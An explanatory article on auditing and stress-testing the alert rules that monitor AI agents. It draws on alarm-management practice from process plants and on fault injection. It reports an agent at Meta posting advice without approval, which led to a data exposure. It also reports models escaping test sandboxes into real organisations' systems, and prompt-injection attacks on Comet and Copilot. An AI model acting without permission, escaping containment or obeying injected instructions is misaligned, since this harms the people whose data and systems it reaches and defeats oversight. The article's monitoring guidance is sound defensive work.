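# Periodic audits and failure simulations for updating the alerting policies of AI agent systems

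## What an alerting policy for AI agents contains and why it goes out of date

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as databases, payment services or a command line. An organisation that runs agents needs an alerting policy, a set of written and configured rules that specify which behaviours require a person's attention, how serious each kind is, who is notified and what happens to the agent in the meantime. Models, tools, uses and attackers change, so a policy written for last year's agents may miss failures in current ones. Periodic audits and failure simulations keep the policy up to date. In a periodic audit, staff review records of agent activity and alerts on a schedule to check that the policy works as intended. In a failure simulation, they deliberately cause or stage a failure to see whether anyone notices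 and handles it.

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta set off an exposure of sensitive data. As The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026) first reported, an employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, some of which was wrong, and this gave engineers access to systems holding company and user data that they had no permission to see. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta ranked the incident Sev 1, the second-highest grade on its scale, and told reporters that "no user data was mishandled".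 Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that Meta's internal report also pointed to additional, unspecified problems that contributed to the incident.

Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that Meta's spokesperson stressed that a person, not the agent, made the technical change. A rule that raised an alert whenever an agent changed access permissions would not have fired at any point in the two hours. The agent's misstep was a forum post, and a rule that checked forum posts could have caught it before anyone acted on it.

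### The parts of an alert rule

A monitor is software, either a fixed rule or a model, that checks traces and raises alerts. A trace is the step-by-step record of one agent run, including its model calls, tool calls and results. In a run like the one at Meta, the trace would include the engineer's request, the model's analysis and the call that posted the answer on the forum. Many monitors raise an alert when some count or score exceeds a set value, called a threshold. Each alert has a severity level, which determines who receives it, how fast they must respond and what intervention follows. Interventions range from reviewing the run later to shutting the agent down.

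Written out in plain words, a complete rule for the Meta situation might run as follows (the numbers are invented):

> Check every tool call that posts or sends a message that anyone other than the agent's user can read. If the trace shows no approval from the user in the ten minutes before the call, hold the message and raise a medium-severity alert. Send the alert to the user and the engineer on duty. Either may release or delete the message; if neither responds within 30 minutes, delete it. If an agent triggers this rule three times in one day, raise the severity to high, suspend the agent and call the security team.

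The ten-minute and three-occurrence thresholds are guesses until somebody tests them. A short approval window holds up messages the user approved fifteen minutes earlier, and a long one lets an old approval cover a new message. The rule also doesn't check whether the advice is correct. An engineer who glanced at the answer and clicked "approve" could have caused the same two-hour incident without triggering an alert.

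Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar rule already in use. Anthropic added it after its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. A classifier (a model that sorts what it reads into categories) watches in real time for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly obtains internet access. When the classifier flags something, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The rule has no severity levels, so everything flagged gets the same response. This makes sense in a test environment, where wrongly ending a task does little harm.

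Any such rule depends on what the trace records, which is often too little. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, found that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that enterprises need for monitoring. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive, and that the data is split among several companies that do not share it. After a silent failure, the run also looks normal and reports no error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the agents themselves missed faults that came without an error message in 41% of trials.

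### Three kinds of alert, and what follows them

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes alerts by how the monitor decides to raise them. The simplest kind uses a fixed threshold, so the monitor raises an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or makes too many repeated tool calls within a set time. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will flag, but it misses an agent that does damage in a single permitted call.

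Anomaly detection uses statistical or deep-learning methods to process signals from the agents and find runs that differ from the rest, which may point to a malfunction. If an agent usually reads five customer records per request and then reads four hundred, the method can flag that run even if nobody has written a rule for it. But the method needs a period of normal operation to learn from, and an unusual run may be harmless.

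The remaining kind uses agents to monitor other agents in real time and flag inconsistencies. A monitor built on a language model can compare what an agent is doing with what its user asked for, which can't be done by counting tool calls, but it requires extra computation. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", models that check other models' outputs for policy violations. These classifiers first added 23% to the cost of running the model. That fell to about 1% after the company applied a light check to all traffic and used the heavier analysis only on the small share that the light check flagged.

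Organisations still have to decide how to respond to the alerts these techniques produce. IMDA asks them to choose an intervention for each type of alert in proportion to the risk, with some human review in every case. A lower-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a higher-priority one may call for a temporary halt until a person has assessed the run. For a catastrophic malfunction or a compromised agent, the framework mentions terminating the agent and using a fallback, which is another way to get the work done. Two alerts of the same technical kind can therefore need very different responses. Repeated tool calls may only mean that a database is slow, in which case a weekly review is enough. IMDA gives attempted unauthorised access as an example of when to stop the workflow at once and escalate to a human supervisor. Responses to anomaly scores and warnings from monitoring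 agents should also depend on the risk. The agent with four hundred customer records should be halted if it can also send email, but perhaps only a note is needed if it cannot.

Halting an agent for every possible problem is impractical because a person has to lift each halt, and few people are available to do it. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and miss real threats among the many false ones, and where 71% of the staff in security operations centres report burnout. Reviewing alerts about agents is even harder because the reviewer also has to understand the agent's task. For example, a person who reviews a flagged loan application has to know enough about lending to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one.

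### How much detection an agent needs

An organisation with many agents and few reviewers has to decide which agents to watch closely. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) offers three factors for that decision. It covers automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the matter to a person.

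Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high for an agent with access to sensitive financial data and low for one that schedules meetings. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure after the agent has acted. Staff can delete whatever an agent produces in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but a bank transfer or an overwritten record may be impossible to undo. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may need hours or days to notice that something went wrong, and by then a scheduled review can prevent little of the damage.

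The third factor, affordances, is what the agent's architecture allows it to do. Affordances are wide when an agent chooses and chains its own tools and keeps its memory between sessions, and narrow when it follows a predefined workflow. Partnership on AI expects failures to become subtler and to cascade as affordances widen, so it recommends layered checks before an action, during it, and across several steps.

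The Meta agent is hard to classify under this scheme because its forum answer was both content for users, one of the report's examples of low stakes, and a sent communication, one of its examples of an irreversible action. Someone judging by stakes alone would have monitored the agent lightly. The harm came from what a reader did with the post, which is easy to leave out when rating the agent's own actions. The factors work better as questions to ask about each action than as a score for the whole agent.

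Even a rough ranking beats what Srikumar and Nguyen describe as current practice, in which engineering budgets decide what companies monitor. They want heavy monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications and much less for one that summarises meeting notes. (Srikumar is also the first-listed author of the Partnership on AI report, so the two publications are one line of argument and not independent support for each other.)

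### Four ways a policy ages

An alerting rule can go out of date when the agent's model changes, even if nobody edits the rule. For example, to catch agents stuck in a loop, a rule might raise an alert when a run uses more than 100,000 tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it also changed the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. According to Anthropic, the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as under Opus 4.6, so a harmless run of 80,000 tokens could count as 108,000 and raise an alert. The newer model also thinks longer at high effort settings, and Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* advises that the switch can take some tuning.

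Upgrading a model can also stop an alert from firing when it should, which is harder to notice than a false alarm. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that after the move from Opus 5, the text the model produces between tool calls comes back empty at the default display setting, although no request fails. A monitor that searches this text for mentions of passwords, for example, would find nothing and raise no alerts. Anyone who looks only at the number of alerts might then think the agents had improved.

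The level of monitoring that an organisation once chose for its models can also become inadequate as models get stronger. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' machines. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest intrusion dated from April. Anthropic found the intrusions only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. A later Anthropic assessment reports that in August the company found a fourth case, from January, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic wrote that threat modelling in which a test range full of fictional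 targets may look low-risk has to change as AI capabilities advance. It had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests, which may have been enough in February 2025, when it began such tests with the much weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A policy goes out of date more visibly when agents gain new tools and permissions. IMDA describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents in phases. In the first phase, from October 2025, developers could not connect the agents to any server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to outside tools. In the second phase, GovTech is opening access to approved servers, starting with the design tool Figma. A rule that raised an alert on every MCP connection would have been right for the first phase, but in the second it would flag each developer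 who opened a design file. Deleting the rule would be worse, because nothing would then flag a connection to an unapproved server. The rule has to cover only servers that are not on the approved list, and someone has to update it each time the list grows. Changes of this sort are common. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

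Sometimes the agent stays much the same but its users change. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company whose case IMDA also describes, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible, so that they can, for instance, tell engineers planning an upgrade about a marketing campaign in the same week. A monitor for those agents would rightly not flag a question about upcoming campaigns, since everyone who asks is an employee. Then the company built Howard, an agent that answers questions from the public. The same monitor, if copied to Howard, would not flag that question from a competitor. Stability gave Howard a separate, curated set of data and had employees vet outside messages before they reached the agent, rather than relying on alerts.

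New threats can also make an alerting policy out of date. Many early safeguards screened what a user typed, on the reasonable assumption that a malicious instruction would come from a malicious user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead hides the instruction in material that the agent reads while it works. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a web page whose hidden text directed Comet, Perplexity's agent, to the user's banking site to extract login details, and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker tell the agent by email to send out the user's files. A rule that checks only the user's messages raises no alert in either case, because the user wrote nothing wrong. Closing this gap requires checking web pages, emails and tool results as well, or checking what the agent does after reading them. IMDA advises organisations to name in advance the changes that should start a review,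 such as a model update or a modified tool.

### Limits on agents and alerts about them

Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that organisations should constrain agents through sandboxes and capability limits instead of monitoring them. An agent that cannot post to a forum, for example, needs no alert about posting there. Limits also apply to every run and don't depend on a reviewer's alertness or judgement. Stability's curated data set and GovTech's ban on MCP servers were both limits, and each removed a whole class of failures that a monitor would otherwise have had to find. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such measures matter, but they reply that constraints depend on someone being able to predict the failures, and that monitoring is meant for failures nobody can predict.

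Anthropic's test incidents support part of each position. A properly sealed environment would have kept those models off the internet, as the objection holds. But Anthropic had foreseen the danger and thought that limit was in place. It was relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the configuration was wrong. OpenAI's test environment was isolated, but according to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped it through a previously unknown vulnerability and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An organisation that has no alert on a limit may learn that it has failed only months later or from the victim.

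However, the reply is too strong if it means that alerts in general cover the unforeseen. A fixed threshold depends on foresight as much as a sandbox does, since somebody had to think of forum posts before writing a rule about them. Only anomaly detection, monitoring agents and people who read traces with an open mind can detect what nobody foresaw, and these are the expensive methods. It therefore makes sense to first remove the permissions that an agent does not need, then put a cheap alert on every remaining limit (for example, on any outbound connection from a sandbox that should have none), and reserve the expensive methods for agents whose work requires wide permissions.

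Any mix of rules needs regular upkeep, in a cycle of audit, simulation, revision and retesting. An audit of stored traces and past alerts might show that users release nine in ten of the forum messages that the rule above holds back, because they had approved them a little earlier than the ten-minute window allows. A simulation tests for failures that the records lack. For example, staff might instruct a test agent to post without approval through a channel that it gained last month, then check whether anyone receives an alert. The results are used chiefly to measure the detection rate, which is the share of real or simulated failures that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless runs that do. The policy's owners then use these figures to revise the rule, here by lengthening the window and adding the new channel. Finally, they run the revised rule over the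 stored traces and repeat the simulation, since a longer window may let through posts that the rule should stop.

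## How a periodic audit of alerts is carried out

To audit the alerts in an agent system, an auditor lists the agents, checks their traces, and compares known risks with the existing rules. The auditor then reviews the alerts that fired and a sample of runs that raised none, looks for rules that no longer work, and writes up the findings. Much of this routine comes from alarm management in chemical plants and refineries, where control room operators have to pick out the few alarms that matter.

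### Alarm management in process plants

In Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms* (2019), the DuPont engineer Nicholas Sands traces alarm overload to the move from control panels to computer screens. Adding an alarm to a panel had cost about $5,000, but adding one to the new systems cost nothing, so engineers added them freely, even for routine events such as a pump turning on. Plants had justified the new systems by cutting the number of operators by about 75%, so far fewer people had to deal with far more alarms. People who set up alerts for agents face the same temptation, because a new rule takes only a few lines of configuration, but someone has to spend time on every alert it raises.

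Sands co-chairs the committee behind ISA-18.2, the alarm management standard that the International Society of Automation (ISA) first published in 2009. IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. ISA-18.2 describes a lifecycle of ten stages. A plant first writes an alarm philosophy, a document of perhaps eight to ten pages that sets definitions, goals and responsibilities. Staff then identify possible alarms, decide which should exist and how urgent each is (rationalisation), design them in detail and put them into service. Once the alarms are in operation, staff maintain them, monitor their performance, and review and approve each change before anyone makes it. The last stage is the audit, whose findings lead to changes in the philosophy. A plant that already has alarms can start at monitoring or at the audit, and so can an organisation already running AI agents.

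ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) distinguishes the three activities in its title. Monitoring means measuring the alarm system's performance, and some of these measurements are continuous, such as a count of alarms per hour. Assessment means comparing the measurements, along with qualitative evidence such as operators' opinions, with the plant's goals. An audit includes both and also examines the working practices around the alarms. In an agent system, a dashboard could do the monitoring, a monthly comparison with targets would be an assessment, and an audit would be needed to discover that an engineer had raised a threshold without consulting anyone.

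Every alarm also needs a justification. It must indicate a problem rather than a normal condition, and the operator must have a defined response to carry out "in minutes, not days", as Sands puts it. Sands reported that when staff applied this test, they removed about half of the alarms and changed 80% of the priorities.

The standards also give figures for how many alarms a person can handle. They assume that an operator needs about ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, collects the figures from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and the British guide EEMUA 191:

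| Measure | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for about 24 hours or longer) | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | under 1% | more than 5% |

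An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A target of 1% of the time in flood still allows about seven hours of flood a month. The guidance recommends that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. According to the guidance, these benchmarks suit large plants with a central control room, and other industries should calibrate them to their own situation.

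Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, who work for the chemical company Solvay, have described what the whole procedure achieved at its plant in Pasadena, Texas, which opened in 2015. Beforehand, stale alarms often filled three or four pages of the operators' screen, and most alarms had the priority "critical" by default. There were so many nuisance alarms that the alarm horn had been off since the plant was commissioned. Operators sometimes failed to notice that key equipment had shut down, and production stopped.

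The plant's team, which included operators from all shifts, reviewed approximately 9,000 alarms in six months. For each alarm they recorded the likely cause, the consequence, the corrective action and the time available to respond. They met twice a month for at most five and a half hours, which means more than two alarms a minute, so they presumably settled many alarms in groups or between meetings. The number of alarms fell by 84%, only 10 to 12 were active at a time, and the plant turned the horn back on. It also got a lower insurance premium, with a rating that only 6% of the insurer's customers reach. But Scofield and colleagues were describing their own project, and a lower alarm load doesn't prove that operators now catch more of the real problems, because removing useful alarms also lowers the load.

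### What carries over to agents

The written justification applies to agent alerts almost unchanged. Each rule should have a recorded cause, consequence, response and time limit, and if nobody can name the response, the rule probably shouldn't raise an alert. Solvay moved notices that needed no timely response out of the alarm list and into a separate display for reports. An organisation could likewise keep items for the weekly review out of the on-duty engineer's queue.

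The reasoning behind the load figures also applies to agent systems, but with different numbers. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes to read a long trace and decide what went wrong can handle at most 24 alerts in an eight-hour day, half the plant operator's rate of one every ten minutes. An auditor can work out the limit by timing a few reviews.

Industrial plants and agents differ mainly in what can be measured. A plant has a fixed set of physical variables, such as the pressure in a pipe or the level in a tank, so engineers can list every sensor from the plant's diagrams and set a safe range for each. The closest equivalent for an agent is a list of its tools and permissions, but no instrument measures whether, for example, an email discloses something it shouldn't. An audit of agents therefore has to include reading what they did in runs that looked normal, because alert counts can't reveal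 a kind of failure that no rule covers.

### Listing the agents and their permissions

For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds. The auditor starts with records the shop already keeps, such as the credentials it has issued to software, its bills for model use, and the permission settings in its database and payment service. The auditor then interviews staff to learn what each agent is for, and makes a table with a row for every agent, showing its owner, model, users and tools, and what each tool can read or change.

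This step fails when an agent is missing from the list. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply across an organisation without central management. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 260 practitioners and leaders at large organisations. Among builders who had deployed fast, 63% said they had already discovered an agent accessing data or systems they hadn't known about. Half of the senior leaders said the same, although 82% of all senior leaders surveyed said they had clear authority to intervene. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software and benefits from worrying figures, but the respondents were reporting discoveries in their own systems.

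A complete list can also contain errors. If the auditor copies the permissions from a design document, the shop's list may show a refund limit of $200 even though the payment service accepts any amount from the agent. It is safer to take permissions from the system that enforces them, or to try a forbidden action on a test account.

### Checking that each agent leaves a usable trace

With the list in hand, the auditor gives each agent a known task and checks the trace. For the shop, the task could be a $10 refund on a test order. The trace should show the customer's request, the order lookup, the refund call with its amount, and the payment service's reply. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent logs, has a longer checklist that covers the run as a whole, individual calls, messages between agents, inputs and results, timing and cost, any reasoning that the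 agent exposes, and the permissions behind each action. The auditor then lists the gaps for each agent.

Partnership on AI's *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* found that records are inconsistent across agent frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build agents, so many agents will have gaps in their records. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) compared agents built on different frameworks and had to gather their records in different ways. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw left session files that the researchers could collect after each run. For agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits, the researchers had to add code that recorded each action as it happened. They then converted all the records to one format with the tool's name, its inputs and result, the sender and recipient, the message, the time and the framework of origin.

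A shared format would remove much of this work, and Srikumar and Nguyen call for one with privacy protections built in from the start. OpenTelemetry, an open project that develops common formats for software records, has been working on conventions for agents, and its *AI Agent Observability* describes the current landscape as fragmented. But agents that share a format can still keep separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an IT-support system in which five agents record their model and tool calls in OpenTelemetry's format, but each writes its own log, so anyone who wants to follow one request across the system has to join them. Only 47% of the builders in Monte Carlo's survey said they could easily trace their systems from end to end when something went wrong.

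Auditors can use only the traces that still exist at the time of the audit. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that Agentverse, a hosting platform for agents, had logs covering only a rolling window and no searchable history for users. Other organisations keep only a sample. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security as a model, where companies coped with the volume by logging, for instance, one packet in a thousand. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents*, research by a vendor, argues against sampling. Google's tracing system Dapper kept one trace in 1,024, which is enough to find a slowdown because it recurs and a later sample will catch it. But the same rate would lose 99.9% of the record of who authorised privileged actions. An organisation can reconcile the two positions by keeping every call that changes something or reads sensitive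 data and sampling the rest.

An auditor also can't tell from a trace alone whether it is complete. According to *AUDITA* (2026), standard agent records have no field that ties a step to a signed identity, and they don't prove that no step is missing. The auditor can find missing steps by comparing the traces with a record that the agent doesn't write. If the payment service lists 412 refunds for the month and the traces contain 405, no monitor could have checked the other seven.

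*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests a fuller entry for each tool call, which would link the call to the session, the agent's plan and the permission it used, and name the version of the policy that allowed it. With the version number, an auditor can judge an old run by the rules in force at the time. To protect privacy, the paper also suggests storing hashes of inputs and outputs (short codes computed from the text) instead of the text itself. This limits audits, because an auditor can use a hash to confirm that a message is the one the agent sent, but can't recover the message from it to judge whether the agent should have sent it.

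### Matching risks to rules

The auditor now compares a list of risks with the list of alert rules. The risks come from the organisation's risk assessment, past incidents and the permissions found earlier. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. In the shop, a malicious instruction in a customer's message might pass from the chat into an order note, which a second agent reads when it prepares refunds.

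The result is a table showing which rule, if any, covers each risk. If no rule covers a risk, the organisation needs a new rule, a tighter permission or a written decision to accept the risk. A rule that covers no risk is a candidate for removal. Solvay's team likewise set out to find missing alarms as much as to question existing ones.

An auditor filling in this table can easily overstate coverage by relying on a rule's name. For example, a rule named "excessive refunds" that flags only single refunds above $200 would miss fraud by an agent that issued fifty refunds of $150. The auditor has to read the rule's condition and try to think of a harmful run that would get past it.

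Risks that arise between agents are the most likely to have no rule. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviewed commercial monitoring and control tools against four layers of control. Only 14% of the tools even partly covered the layer for interactions between agents, such as a failure that spreads from one to the next, and none covered it fully. At least 82% of the tools covered each of the other three layers at least partly. An organisation that takes its rules from its monitoring product will probably have the same gap.

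### Reviewing the alerts that fired

The auditor needs the alert log, the traces behind the alerts and the record of what staff did. For each alert, the auditor checks whether there was a real failure, whether the right person heard about it in time, and whether the intervention helped. The auditor then calculates the precision of each rule, which is the share of its alerts that point to a real failure, and lists the alerts that went to the wrong person or were seen too late. For example, an alert about a suspicious refund may be correct but useless if it goes to someone who is on holiday.

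Closing notes are a weak basis for this review because staff with a full queue may mark an alert as a false alarm after a glance, which makes a rule's precision look worse than it is. The auditor should therefore judge some alerts from the trace before reading the note, preferably with help from someone who didn't write the rules. Approval records need the same scrutiny. IMDA advises organisations to monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, to guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. An employee who approved 300 held refunds in a row at four seconds each wasn't really checking them.

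The alert log also leaves out failures that people discovered only in other ways. In Monte Carlo's survey, 52% of the builders discovered issues through customer complaints. The auditor should collect complaints, corrected transactions and incident reports from the period, look for an alert that matches each one, and take every failure without a matching alert back to the table of risks and rules.

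### Reading runs that raised no alert

Some failures produce neither an alert nor a complaint, so the auditor also has to read a sample of runs that produced neither. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) notes that some degradation in agents doesn't show up in the usual infrastructure measurements, and that people can detect it only by reading the logs one by one.

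These runs are hard to judge. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains that a conventional web service counts as healthy when it returns a success code, but an agent can return the same code with a wrong answer. The cause of a failure may also come many steps before the symptom. In the paper's example, an outdated memory record at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. An auditor who checks only the last few steps would see reasonable work based on a false premise. The auditor should therefore read the trace from the start and compare the result with outside evidence, such as the shop's refund policy and the delivery record.

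Part of the sample should be random, because only a random sample supports an estimate of how many failures the rules miss. Rarer failures require a larger random sample. A hundred runs, for example, will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand. The rest of the sample can be runs with high stakes or unusual behaviour. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes finding unusual runs by measuring how varied an agent's actions and tool choices are. A change from the usual level can show that an agent has become more erratic or has started to rely on one tool. However, the same number can mean different things for different tasks, and the study used only three tasks, with one run of each per framework, so the method is better suited to choosing which traces to read than to judging them.

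IMDA reports that Dayos, a Singapore-based company, runs an audit of this kind on its own IT support. Dayos replaced its ticketing software with an agent that reads every internal IT request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before the launch, staff scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 10% of tickets, such as security changes, were too risky for the agent to work on. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent handles the remaining 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer. For these, it proposes an action and the user confirms it or objects.

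Dayos audits those automated tickets. For every action, the agent saves a reasoning chain that records how it classified the ticket and how confident it was. A designated reviewer checks a cross-section of these records "biweekly", presumably every two weeks. Dayos considers this enough because it can reverse every automated action and so correct an error without lasting damage.

This division of effort is sensible because the audit covers tickets that nobody else reviews. But the automated group also includes access requests, which aren't fully reversible. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what someone read in the meantime. The mistake could go unnoticed for up to two weeks if the reviewer happens to pick that ticket, and longer otherwise. The user's confirmation doesn't help, because the person who confirms is the one who wanted the access. An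 alert on any grant of access to sensitive systems would close most of this gap. The reviewer should also check the ticket's classification first, because a permission change that the agent mistakes for a routine access request never reaches the engineers. The case study doesn't report a sample size or the number of errors found, so it can serve as a model for setting up such an audit but not as evidence of how much one catches.

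### Rules that never fire, always fire or are switched off

The auditor next counts the alerts from each rule over the whole period and reads the history of that rule's settings. For each rule that stands out, the auditor decides whether to repair it, narrow it, retire it or switch it back on.

A rule that has never fired may be broken, or the failure it is meant to detect may not have happened yet. The alert log is empty in both cases. The monitor from the previous section, which searched for passwords in text that a new model no longer displayed, would have logged no alerts, and neither would a working monitor on an agent that behaved perfectly. Auditors can tell the two apart by staging the failure and checking whether the rule fires, so every rule that has never fired should go on the list for the next round of simulations.

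Plant engineers call alarms that repeat often and needlessly "bad actors". The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with these, because a small amount of work removes a large part of the load. If the alarm priorities are also badly out of balance, it advises reviewing the full alarm list, because fixing alarms one at a time could then make things worse. Often the fix is to add a condition to the alarm. At Solvay, an alarm for low pressure after a pump used to sound whenever someone turned the pump off, until the team set it to sound only when the pump was running. Similarly, a rule that flags repeated calls to the shop's payment service could check whether the service was down at the time. Deleting a noisy rule is riskier because it may be the only one that covers some risk, so the auditor should first look it up in the table of risks and rules.

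Staff also switch rules off, usually for a good reason that later stops applying. Industrial plants let operators "shelve" a nuisance alarm, with controls such as a time limit after which it turns back on automatically. Solvay's horn had no such limit. An auditor of AI agents should list every disabled rule with the person who disabled it, the reason and an end date. If nobody remembers the reason, the default should be to switch the rule back on and watch what it flags.

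### Writing up the findings

A useful audit produces findings that people can act on, not just a long list of defects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the policy that applied, the person responsible and a procedure that can change the consequences. It warns that more logging can appear to close a gap in accountability even when nobody has gained the authority to intervene. An audit finding such as "Improve refund monitoring" similarly sounds like a result but doesn't give anyone a specific task.

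A finding should instead state what the auditor saw, why it matters, who will fix it and by when. For the shop, one might read as follows:

> In March the agent issued 38 refunds to customers whose parcels had arrived. None raised an alert, because the refund rule checks only the amount. By 30 April, the head of payments will propose a rule that also checks the delivery record. The evidence for this finding is the traces of the 38 runs and the courier's delivery list.

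The proposal still needs approval before anyone changes the live rule. The auditor makes sure that the owner named in the finding has accepted the job and has the authority to do it.

Assigning an owner to a finding can be hard. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff, published by Cisco in October 2026. Of the respondents, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main challenge in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it. Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because it sells monitoring tools through its subsidiary Splunk, but divided responsibility is plausible. An agent that issues refunds, for example, involves software engineers, the payments team and security staff. If those teams can't agree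 on an owner, the auditor should take the finding to a manager above all of them. The next audit should begin with overdue findings.

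## How faults are injected into agents and their tools

Fault injection uses software to change a message, delay or result at a chosen point in an agent run. A team can use it to test the alert rules that an audit found had never fired. For example, the online shop could make the courier's tracking service return nothing when the refund agent looks up a parcel, then check what the agent does and whether anyone receives an alert.

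Engineers have long injected faults into hardware, operating systems and networks. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of messages between agents, lists some of the tools engineers use on ordinary software. NetEm delays, drops, duplicates or corrupts network traffic, and Gremlin disturbs the messages between the services that make up an application. Chaos engineering injects faults into a production system, meaning one that customers are using. Engineers state a hypothesis about what the system can withstand, inject a fault and observe what happens, as *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a well-known example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts replacements automatically.

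The same paper cites research that attributed up to 92% of critical failures to flaws in exception handling, the code that should run when something goes wrong. That code rarely runs in normal operation, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed for a long time, and the same is true of alert rules.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose the shop has adopted the rule proposed after its audit, which raises an alert when the agent refunds a delivered parcel. The team wants to know whether the rule still works when the tracking lookup fails.

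The team begins by defining normal behaviour. They create 20 test orders whose parcels have arrived, and have test customers claim that the parcels are lost. Without a fault, the agent should look up each parcel, see that it arrived and refuse the refund. The team records the number of refunds, the number of alerts and how long each run takes.

Next they write down a hypothesis: "If the tracking lookup returns an empty result, any refund that follows will raise a medium-severity alert to the payments team within five minutes." The hypothesis names the alert, the recipient and the time limit, so the result can clearly contradict it. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly recommends documenting in advance which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take.

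The team then chooses where to inject the fault. Here they inject it into the connection between the agent and the tracking tool, and only for the first lookup in each run. Shutting down the tracking service would also affect other programs that use it, and the team wouldn't be able to tell which effects mattered.

Now they run the same orders several times with the fault and several times without it, because agents vary from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a difference between one clean run and one faulted run is weak evidence that the fault had an effect. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces the variation by recording every tool response in the clean run and replaying those responses in the faulted run, with exactly one changed. If the agent makes a call that it didn't make in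 the clean run, the call goes to the real tool.

The team has to check that the fault reached the agent before looking for alerts. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* removed or altered specific tools in some trials, but the faults took effect in only 71% to 74% of those trials because the agent never called the tool in the rest. A trial in which the fault never takes effect can't show whether an alerting rule works.

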